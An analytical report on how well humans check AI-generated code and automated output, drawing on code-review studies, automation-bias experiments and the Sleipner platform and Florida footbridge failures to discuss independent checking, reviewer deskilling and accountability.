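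A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The problem seems to have been that there were too many AI-authored pull requests.

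### What flat revert rates say about quality

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. If less human review had let through many obviously bad changes, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers made unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-authored changes, though they call that check coarse. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

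This is real evidence, because almost a third of changes were going in without human review, and engineers would probably have undone more of them if many had soon broken the product. Perhaps the AI-generated code was good, or the automated reviewers caught the worst faults. The earlier human reviews may also have caught fewer serious faults than people assumed.

However, a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Security holes that nobody has exploited don't lead to reverts, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

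Although the revert rate stayed flat, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level because developers were submitting so much more. Customers are affected by the total number of failures, which can rise when a product changes twice as often, even if each change is as safe as before.

Reverts are a particularly poor measure of deskilling because the engineers whose ability is in question must notice the faults themselves. If they became worse at tracing failures to their causes, that alone could lower the revert rate. The study did not test what any developer could do without AI.

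The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that went unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or developers may have abandoned more low-effort experiments. The merge rate is also weak evidence of quality, because the standard for approval may have changed.

### Whether reviewers look less closely

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub projects during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Reviewers also requested changes half as often.

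In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agent-written changes had not become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the results best, because reviewers whose approval rates rose also wrote fewer comments.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. The agents' makers also updated them during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was reasonable. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

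Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in their own sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026, this had dropped to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Both findings could be true, since they cover mostly different months, and more changes may get some review while each regular reviewer looks less closely. Independent review of agent-written code also looks more common than review of human code if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less common if that developer counts as the author.

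Other counts are equally sensitive to method:

- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but cautions that maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people were responsible for it.
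- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Without AI the pattern was the reverse.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

The result in *On Autopilot?* is the most worrying if it holds up, because people who don't know a program well are the least able to check an AI's changes to it, and so most need a careful reviewer.

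These studies recorded comments, approvals and waiting times, but none measured how many faults the reviewers missed. Nobody can calculate the reviewers' detection rates without known faults to count, like those planted in the 747 simulator. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly criticizes such studies for giving little insight into how individual reviewers judge AI-authored changes.

### A feedback loop built from opinions

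Agarwal and colleagues propose that shallow review also makes people worse at reviewing, which might do lasting damage. They gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, took a random sample of 3,100 recent ones about code review, and had a language model label the claims in them. The researchers themselves then used those labels to build a theory of 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 relationships between them.

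Several of the relationships form a loop. AI increases the amount of code, so reviewers have more to read and read it less closely. They therefore learn less from each review and understand less of the program. They also write less code themselves, which weakens the coding skill they need for reviewing. One developer asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" With less understanding and weaker skills, reviewers are less able to review the next change.

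The researchers built this theory from opinions and say they have proposed it, not validated it. Their sources over-represent early adopters, include companies with products to sell, and may include some text written by AI. A claim is not more likely to be true because many people repeat it online, particularly if they read each other's posts. The researchers also chose which factors to separate and how to connect them, and acknowledge that another team might have chosen differently.

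Separate studies support some links in this loop. The pattern at the company He and colleagues studied fits the claim that a heavier load makes reviews shallower. The gap on debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's trial fits the claim that writing code helps people learn to find faults. But the link that completes the loop is untested, because no study here follows reviewers to measure whether shallower reviewing reduces their skill.

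Even if every link in the loop exists, the decline could level off. Suppose that reviewers' detection rate falls by 10 percentage points, which causes a further fall of 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total loss approaches 20 points. If each fall instead caused another of the same size, the detection rate would keep falling until reviewers found nothing. The theory gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it cannot predict which of these would happen. A firm would have to measure its reviewers' detection rate more than once to find out.

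### The view that reviewing teaches

Some developers in the same collection believe that reviewing AI-generated code improves their skills. One says that it "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". This is plausible, because reviewers see many more solutions than they could write and have to think about how each might fail. Senior engineers have also long used code review to teach juniors, who learn from the comments on their own work. Agarwal and colleagues include this benefit in their theory, in which deeper review builds skill and the loop can be beneficial as well as harmful.

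Both camps can therefore agree that approving a change without studying it teaches very little. They differ on whether careful review could replace the practice of writing code. The zic-zac-zoe study gives a small reason to doubt that it could, since the few students who reviewed an agent's changes carefully still understood their programs less well than those who wrote or adapted the code themselves. But these students were checking their own projects, so the result is weak evidence about experienced engineers who review other people's work every day.

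Feedback probably matters a good deal. A programmer whose code fails finds out quickly and has to work out why, but a reviewer who approves a faulty change may never hear about it, especially if the fault surfaces months later and someone else fixes it. Reviewing could teach more if firms traced serious faults back to the original reviews and showed the reviewers what they had missed. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest a display showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside data on later defects.

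They also suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many agent-written changes. This conflicts with sending all such changes to senior staff, which gives the most practice to the people who already have the most experience. A firm could instead have a junior engineer review a change first and write down any faults, have a senior engineer review it without seeing those notes, and then compare the results. The junior would get practice with prompt feedback, and the firm would learn how often each misses what the other finds. This would take more of the senior engineers' time, which is already scarce, so a firm might do it for only a sample of changes. The firm would also have to start while it still has senior engineers who can find the faults that juniors miss.

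## Adding a second checker: experiments with faulty automation

In laboratory experiments, the experimenters decide when a machine will be wrong, so they can count the errors that people miss, which studies of code review at real companies cannot do. They can therefore test whether two people catch more errors than one person does. Most participants have been students at simulated control panels, which are much simpler than a code base or a structural design.

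### Errors that appear only with an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

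The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and failing to respond to one of these is an omission error. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion implies 35% for the aided group, but its other totals agree with 41%.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and following one of these is a commission error. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), although the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted the aid.

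The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. However, anyone who simply obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own monitoring added almost nothing.

Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66). They may have been treating the aid as a colleague who was already keeping watch. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they made.

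### One student or two

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a human colleague would help. It involved 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" handled the joystick and all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

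On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). A second person made no significant difference to either number. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions also did not help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise conclude, in the version published in 2000, that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

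The result is stronger evidence against the full benefit of an independent second check than against a smaller benefit. If one person overlooks about a third of the events and a second person independently overlooks a third of those, only a ninth of the events get past both. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large. It could easily have missed the effect of a second person who prevented only a quarter of the omissions.

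The experimenters also varied what they told participants beforehand, and this did affect how many wrong instructions they followed:

| What participants learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the map and gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to rely on such aids too much, in two specific ways | 2.59 |

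Only the explanation in the last row made a statistically significant difference. Even then, participants followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not reduce omissions. One likely reason is that an instruction at least reminds people to check it, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid doesn't announce an event. A reviewer of AI-generated code has a similar problem with a missing safety check, because there is no suspicious line to examine.

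### Why each person may check less

Engineers often duplicate a component to make a system more reliable, which works best when the two copies fail independently. People who know that someone else is doing the same job are not independent, because they tend to put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. According to one explanation, people work hard on a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to affect the result. One careful person can usually do all the checking, so each of two checkers may reasonably think their own check will make little difference.

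The opposite effect is also possible, since people often work harder on familiar tasks when others are present. Skitka's experiment recorded errors but not how much each person checked, so it could not show which effect occurred. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how much people checked in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016).

Their 36 participants, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that both would get credit for any error either of them found. Partners could not see each other's screens and were not allowed to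 talk.

Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner each checked 85. The gap grew over the session as people working alone checked slightly more and those with partners checked slightly less. Together, pairs covered an average of 125 diagnoses, counting each one that at least one partner checked. This was not significantly more than the 112 checked by one person, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second checker.

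Their figures do not quite show that. On average, people working alone left about 32 diagnoses unchecked and pairs left 19, which would be a worthwhile improvement if it held up in a larger experiment. If both partners had checked as much as people did alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, only about seven would have gone unchecked. By this estimate, loafing roughly halved the gain from adding a second person. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment shows how often people checked but not how many errors they would have caught.

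*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even when the experimenters combined the partners' results, the teams did no better than one person working alone.

Whether a loss of 25% is enough to cancel the benefit depends on how good people are to begin with. If each partner finds a share *q* of the failures, and they miss failures independently, the pair finds:

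**Share found by the pair = 1 − (1 − *q*)²**

Setting this equal to the share that one person finds alone gives the point at which the second checker becomes useless:

| Share one person finds alone | Share each partner must find for the pair to match that | Fall in each partner's detection rate that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

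A 25% fall cancels the benefit of pairing only if one person working alone would find at least about 89% of the failures. The teams' lack of advantage suggests either that people working alone were very good at this task or that partners tended to miss the same failures. Reviewers who find only half of the flaws could put in much less effort when paired and still be worth pairing, provided they miss different flaws. However, reviewers who have lost the same skills may well miss the same flaws.

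People may loaf more in larger groups. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Under the escape formula, by contrast, adding a reviewer with the same detection rate never worsens the result, because the formula does not account for what reviewers know about each other.

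All these pairs worked side by side on the same task, whereas a code reviewer usually receives a change after its author has finished. The same mechanism could lead an author who expects a review to test less, and a reviewer who assumes that the author tested the change to read less closely. However, these experiments did not examine work that passes from one person to another.

### Making people answerable for their checking

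*Redundant Automation Monitoring* also tested a remedy. Some of the people who shared the task expected to receive feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. They had not yet received the feedback, so these results came from expecting it rather than learning from it.

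A software firm could copy this by telling each reviewer which planted faults they had missed. An approval form with two names on it does not show how well either reviewer checked. If Amazon did require two reviews of changes to its shopping systems, as reported, this research suggests that the second review would have been more useful if each reviewer had received such feedback.

Other attempts to make people accountable have had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did double-check the automation more. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Airline pilots may also already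 feel so responsible that an experimenter can do little to make them feel more so.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters had made accountable. So accountability can help in some settings, perhaps especially when an aid is wrong so often that people soon benefit from checking it.

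*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports more recent experiments on text from generative AI. There were six, with 1,370 people in total, including one with 160 service employees. When people had little accountability for monitoring the AI's output, they were more likely to neglect checking it and to confirm false information. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this worse. When employees depended heavily on one another's work, complacency reduced their willingness to oversee the AI more sharply. This is consistent with the loafing results but does not test them directly. Accountability for the outcome weakened the link between complacency and the tendency to follow wrong output.

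Le and Kunz studied service work and partly measured what people were inclined or willing to do, which may differ from how many errors they would catch in a long technical document. The results still give a firm reason to explicitly make checking part of someone's job, and to allow time for it, before relying on a second person to make up for a hurried first person.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

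Trainees usually practise with an automated aid that is working properly. Researchers in Berlin used a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system to test whether seeing the aid fail would make trainees check it more. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Operators could check whether it was right by examining tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

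In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students to find and manage faults by hand, then introduced a diagnostic aid and warned them all that it might fail. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced failures in training.

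The advantage disappeared when the aid missed another fault later in the test. By then the first group had also experienced a failure, and only 22% of them overlooked the second fault, compared with 18% of the others. The first group seems to have learned from the real failure what it had not learned from the warning.

At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with hardly any difference between the groups. From the missed alarms, the students had learned to watch for faults that the aid did not report, but not to question its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees met false diagnoses instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. An engineer who trains only on faulty lines of code might likewise become no better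 at noticing what an AI tool has left out.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) studied false diagnoses with a larger group, 88 engineering students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. All of them then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 who had seen the earlier failure accepted the final diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only 11 people who made the error.

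The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because a common explanation for poor monitoring is "learned carelessness", in which people skip a check, suffer no harm and check less the next time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) use this idea to explain how complacency develops with reliable systems. Complacency may take longer than a two-hour session to develop. Trust partly recovered after the early failure, which suggests that one demonstration might not protect an engineer for months. The experiment ended the same day, so it doesn't show how often a firm should repeat the demonstration.

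Checking more readings also did not guarantee that students would find the error. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Four of these five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Anyone who relies on a log showing that a reviewer opened every file could therefore overestimate how much of the change the reviewer examined.

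### Ability that people have but do not use

Most people in these experiments could have found the errors they missed. Skitka's students caught 97% of the unannounced events when they had no aid. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of finding and managing faults by hand. But a fifth of those who had not experienced a failure before accepted a wrong diagnosis. Le and Kunz describe complacency as "a shift in employee vigilance rather than a lack of technical competence".

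Feedback, accountability and experience of failures can therefore help by getting people to use an ability they already have, which a junior who never learned to trace a fault lacks. None of these experiments tested whether a partner or a warning makes up for an ability that people have lost.

Reviewers can appear more skilled when they have only become more suspicious. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are flawed and that a reviewer who cannot tell good code from bad starts rejecting a fifth of all changes at random. On average, the reviewer will stop ten flawed changes, a detection rate of 20%, but will also reject 190 sound ones. A firm that tests its reviewers with planted faults therefore needs to count the sound changes they reject and ask them to explain what is wrong with the changes they stop.

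## Structural engineers: independent checks of computer analysis

For decades, structural engineers have used computers to calculate the forces in their designs. They also have long-standing rules about who must check the results, and an unusual structure may require a checker from another firm. Such checks did not prevent the loss of a Norwegian gas platform in 1991 or the collapse of a Florida footbridge in 2018. Neither case involved AI, but in both the designers accepted a calculated force that was little more than half the true one.

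### How a computer model misjudged a concrete wall

The Sleipner A offshore platform was to stand on a concrete base made of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. On 23 August 1991 the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger so that the deck could later float into place above it. This exposed the base to higher water pressure than it would meet in service. About five metres short of the planned depth, a wall gave way and water entered a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people on board escaped before the structure sank. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million, including $180 million for the base.

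The wall belonged to a "tricell", one of the small triangular gaps where the cells met. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, which pushed their walls towards the emptier spaces on the other side. The load bends such a wall in the middle, like a shelf held at both ends, and creates a slicing force, called shear, at the supports.

The designers calculated the forces by the finite element method, in which a program divides a structure into small blocks and works out how each one deforms. The program calculates values at a limited number of points and estimates the values between them, so the blocks must be small enough and regular enough in shape where forces change quickly. Sleipner's model had 23,000 blocks, but those at the ends of the tricell walls were too large and irregular. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*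 (1991), the state oil company Statoil found that the calculated shear there was 53% of the correct value. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, gives the same error as a 47% underestimate.

*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), which is based on company reports and interviews with the engineers, traces how the model became so coarse. The designers wanted a light structure but found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. Rather than thicken the walls, they filled in the sharp corners, which shortened the walls and added little weight. Colleagues thought this was a smart solution. The change also reduced the number of blocks across the modelled wall from six to four, which nobody expected to affect the accuracy.

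### What a hand calculation would have shown

Nobody needs a finite element model to find the shear at the ends of such a wall. If the water presses evenly and the two ends are alike, each end must carry half the total push:

**Shear at each end = water pressure × length of wall ÷ 2**

At 65 metres, about the depth at which Sleipner's wall failed, water presses on each square metre of wall with the weight of about 65 tonnes. A strip of wall 5 metres long and one metre high would therefore carry about 325 tonnes, or about 160 at each end. A computer result that was 53% of the correct value would have been about 86 tonnes at each end. An engineer who made this estimate would have known that something was badly wrong without knowing how the program worked.

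*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, carries out this check on a simplified tricell. The table compares its hand calculation with a finely divided computer model for a pressure of one newton per square metre on a strip one metre deep.

| Force at the end of the wall | By hand | Refined computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Shear | 2.5 N | 2.5 N |
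| Force along the wall | 1.11 N | about 1.2 N |
| Bending moment | 2.08 Nm | about 1.8 Nm |

The shear agrees exactly because it follows from equilibrium, the requirement that the forces on a stationary object balance. The other two values depend on how much the surrounding concrete deforms, so the hand calculation only approximates them. It still comes within about 15%, close enough to easily reveal a force that was wrong by half.

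NAFEMS also found that a computer model can contain the correct shear even when its stresses give a different value. The forces that the program reports at the corners of the blocks balance the water pressure, but an engineer who instead adds up the stresses inside the blocks can get a very different answer. With a coarse model, this method gave shear in the wrong direction at one position. With the finest model, the answer still varied by about 20% of the true value, depending on which side of the section the engineer used. Knowing that the forces have to balance gives an engineer a reason to distrust such a result, which someone who only knows how to operate the program may copy into the design.

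But a correct shear force alone would not have made the wall safe, because the designers also overestimated how much shear the concrete could resist. According to the formulas in the building code they used, the wall should have survived to a water depth of 120 metres, almost twice the depth at which it broke. The design required only 105 metres, which is the intended 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5. If the 120-metre figure already assumes the correct shear, an engineer could have calculated the force by hand, applied the code faithfully and still approved the wall. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. The hand calculation would have given the team a strong reason to recheck the design, but the recheck would have required someone who understood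 how concrete fails.

### Why nobody caught it

The Sleipner team checked parts of the design by hand. Its software analysed several thousand places under several hundred load combinations and flagged the critical ones for engineers to check. Because the software had underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it did not flag the ends of the tricell walls. The manual check therefore depended on the program it was supposed to test. An engineer who asks an AI tool which parts of its design need review has the same problem, however carefully the engineer reviews those parts.

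Norwegian Contractors had found cracks in the tricell corners of an earlier platform, Statfjord A, in the 1970s, and later designs had included extra steel to stop such cracks from spreading. An experienced engineer could have chosen to check the corners by hand for that reason alone. But the company believed it had solved the problem, and it had since built several platforms successfully.

Veritec, an outside firm Statoil had hired to review selected documents, raised a concern that long, narrow blocks in the model might affect the accuracy of the results. Two consultants reviewed the irregular blocks and proposed changing some, but the team left those in the tricells alone. The angles of those blocks were off by up to 26 degrees, within the 45 degrees the handbook allowed. Wackers also describes a proposal to put a minimum amount of reinforcing steel at every level of the wall, regardless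 of the computer results. The team rejected it, partly because of the weight and cost and partly because they trusted the analysis. Collins and colleagues calculate that continuing the steel ties higher up the wall would have let it withstand another 20 metres of water.

Wackers concludes from this history that there was "NO ERROR". He argues that the engineers made reasonable choices by the standards of their time, that no rule forbade the blocks they used, and that the mistakes became obvious only after the platform sank. He is right that hindsight makes the wall that failed easier to find among thousands of other places. But his argument defends the individual choices better than the result. Although the size of the blocks is a matter of judgement, a wall's supports have to carry the whole load on it. The error in the shear existed before the accident, whether or not anyone had a reason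 to look for it.

The accident also does not show that the designers had lost their skills. Wackers describes them as one of Norway's leading groups of experts on offshore concrete. They resemble the students in the automation experiments who could have found a fault but did not check for it.

### Designing the replacement

Statoil had promised to deliver gas from October 1993, and Collins and colleagues estimate that lost production could cost $1 million a day. Correcting the computer programs would take a long time. Collins and colleagues say the engineers therefore designed the new base with the "slide-rule era techniques" used for the first platforms of this type 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, the engineers had designed the whole structure by hand, and most of it was already built.

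Wackers gives a different account, in which the new base largely followed the original design, with thicker walls and better corners, and the engineers used manual calculations to check the computer analysis. NAFEMS repeats the claim that engineers designed the new base by hand, but it takes this from earlier publications, so it is not independent confirmation.

Both accounts have some authority. Collins and Vecchio, two of the engineers who wrote the first, had worked for the firm that designed the structure, while Wackers had access to internal reports and interviewed people involved. The accounts are partly compatible, since engineers could have kept the overall layout and recalculated the walls and steel by hand. But they disagree about whether the hand calculations came first or served as a check on the computer. Both support the conclusion that the engineers could still work out the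 important forces without relying on the program whose results had been wrong. The new base received its deck on 29 April 1993, 20 months after the accident, whereas the original base had taken about three years to design and build.

The methods were only about 20 years old, so some of the engineers who had used them could still have been working. A firm whose staff had only designed with AI could not count on having such engineers. It might have old textbooks and calculations on file, but its staff would have to learn the methods during an emergency.

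The engineers also checked their older methods by testing full-scale sections of the new structure. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) describes similar tests that Norwegian Contractors commissioned on eight sections, which confirmed the cause of the failure. Better computer analysis was also accurate. The first run of a University of Toronto model predicted that the wall would fail under 62 metres of water, close to the actual 65.

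Ivar (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, recommended emphasizing basic structural mechanics more in teaching and adding automatic warnings to commercial software. A warning can reach every user of the program, but only about problems its developers anticipated. Understanding equilibrium also helps an engineer with a new program, if the engineer remembers to apply it.

### The Florida bridge and its calculations

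The footbridge at Florida International University in Miami was also an unusual concrete structure, with a single row of concrete columns and diagonals joining its deck to a canopy above. On 15 March 2018, before the bridge was complete, the 174-foot main span fell onto a busy road and killed six people. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes the collapse to errors by the design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, in calculating both the load on one joint and the joint's strength.

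At this joint, near the north end, a diagonal member pushed down on the deck, which clamped the two together, and sideways along it, which could make the member slide off. The true sliding force was nearly twice what FIGG had calculated. FIGG had run several computer models, and their results for the joints varied significantly. Its model of the finished bridge gave the largest forces at the two ends of the span, but FIGG took its design forces from other models. Even without an outside reviewer, someone comparing the results could have asked why they disagreed.

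To calculate the joint's strength, FIGG used a standard formula which, with the values it chose, comes to:

**Resistance to sliding = 0.9 × (strength of the steel crossing the joint + clamping force)**

The clamping force came from the weight of the bridge. Engineers usually multiply a load that endangers a structure by more than 1, in case the real load is higher than expected. If a load helps hold the structure together, the cautious choice is to multiply it by less than 1. FIGG multiplied the helpful clamping force by 1.25. The Federal Highway Administration strongly recommends 0.9 here and considers 1.0 the highest reasonable figure. FIGG therefore relied on 39% more clamping force than the recommended factor would have given.

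The design code did not explicitly require 0.9 for this calculation, so a reviewer who only checked the work against the written rules might not have objected. To see the mistake, the reviewer had to ask whether a heavier bridge would make the joint safer or less safe, and what would happen if the weight helping the joint were less than assumed.

### A review that left out the joints

Florida required an independent peer review because the bridge used a new type of structure and new construction methods. Under the state's manual, the reviewer had to verify the design using different programs and separate processes, rather than only read the designer's calculations.

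FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices for the review. In June 2016 the Florida Department of Transportation told it that the reviewer had to come from a separate firm, and FIGG had not budgeted for one. The engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000 for a thorough review and warned that a lower fee might mean less effort. Two other firms had bid $85,000 and $63,000. Within a day or so Louis Berger agreed to $61,000. It also cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven, though the agreed scope of work stayed the same.

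Louis Berger built its own model in a different program, so its review was independent in that respect. But the firm analysed the finished bridge as a single structure, without examining the joints or the stages of construction. The bridge fell during construction because a joint failed. The engineer who did the review later told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that "the budget and time to do this actually was not agreed upon". The state's manual did not specifically require a check of every joint, but other guidelines that applied to the review called for checks of the construction phases.

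Louis Berger nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans had passed independent review and met the requirements. A reader could not tell from the letters that the review had left out the joints.

The NTSB also found that Louis Berger was not qualified to do the review, although the firm had assured FIGG that it held the relevant state approval. Equipment World's *NTSB* reports that, according to the investigators, the state had not approved the firm for this review, the firm lacked the required experience, and the Florida Department of Transportation had failed to notice. It is unclear whether a better-qualified firm would have found the errors for the same fee. The reviewer already knew that the joints deserved attention, and a more experienced engineer without the time to analyse them might also have missed the errors. But an experienced firm might have refused to certify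 the bridge without that analysis.

### How the engineers judged the cracks

Cracks appeared at the under-designed joints as soon as the bridge had to support its own weight, and they grew over the next 19 days. Two days before the collapse, some were three to four inches deep. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019) reports that they were 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept.

The construction and inspection firms saw the cracks and asked FIGG what to do. FIGG's engineer of record, the person responsible for the design, repeatedly answered that they posed no safety concern. His repair plan called for workers to retighten steel rods inside the diagonal, and he did not obtain an independent review of it. The bridge collapsed while the crew was carrying out the plan, with traffic still using the road below.

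Judging the cracks tested evaluation ability and did not require repeating the calculations. The concrete was behaving in a way the design had not predicted, so either the design or the construction needed urgent investigation. The engineer of record seems to have trusted his analysis over this evidence, much as the pilots with a faulty altimeter kept relying on it despite a working one nearby.

The NTSB also criticised the builder, the inspection firm, the university and the state for failing to stop work and close the road. Each could have done so without knowing how to design a truss. Asking the designer for an explanation was sensible, but accepting whatever answer the designer gives is not an independent check. Each organisation may also have expected another to act, as partners in the monitoring experiments apparently did.

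The table lists the checks in the two cases and what might have made each more effective.

| Check | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation of shear in Sleipner's wall | Apparently nobody did one | A rule requiring it at places chosen by an engineer, not the software |
| Outside review of Sleipner's computer model | Veritec questioned the blocks, but the team kept those in the tricells | A requirement to repeat the analysis with smaller blocks |
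| Peer review of the Florida bridge | Louis Berger left out the joints and construction stages | A qualified firm with enough time, and a certificate listing what it had checked |
| Inspection of the cracks | Inspectors reported them, but the designer dismissed them | A duty to stop work until someone outside the design firm had judged them |
| Review of the Florida repair plan | FIGG did not obtain one | A rule requiring one before the repair |

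Better process controls could have addressed most of these failures, because people had not done a check or had not acted on its findings. Training would have mattered more for interpreting the cracks and recognising that assuming a larger clamping force was not cautious. The NTSB recommended that peer reviews cover joints and construction stages, which would close the gap in Louis Berger's review. However, an engineer who did not understand the clamping force could analyse every joint and still repeat FIGG's mistake.

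### Matching the check to the risk

Florida's rule is an example of graded checking, in which a riskier structure needs a more independent check. British highway practice uses four categories, from 0 to 3. For a simple structure, another engineer in the same team may do the check. Category 2 requires a separate team, which can belong to the same organisation, and Category 3, for complex or unconventional structures, requires a team from a different organisation. The British standard for temporary works, such as scaffolding and supports for fresh concrete, has a similar scale. In its upper categories, the checker is expected to work without the designer's calculations.

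Having the checker start from the drawings and loads is particularly useful for AI-generated work. A reviewer who starts by reading a polished calculation may follow its assumptions without noticing them. Without that calculation, the checker has to choose a method, and a disagreement between the two results then reveals a problem. The check is weaker if the designer and the checker give the same task to the same AI tool, even if they work for different companies.

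Grading also reserves scarce skill for the designs that need it most. But placing a structure in the right category itself takes judgement, and Florida put the bridge in the right category and still got an inadequate review. A firm that uses AI could consider the tool's track record alongside the usual criteria of size and complexity, since a routine beam may deserve more checking if the AI has never designed one of that type.

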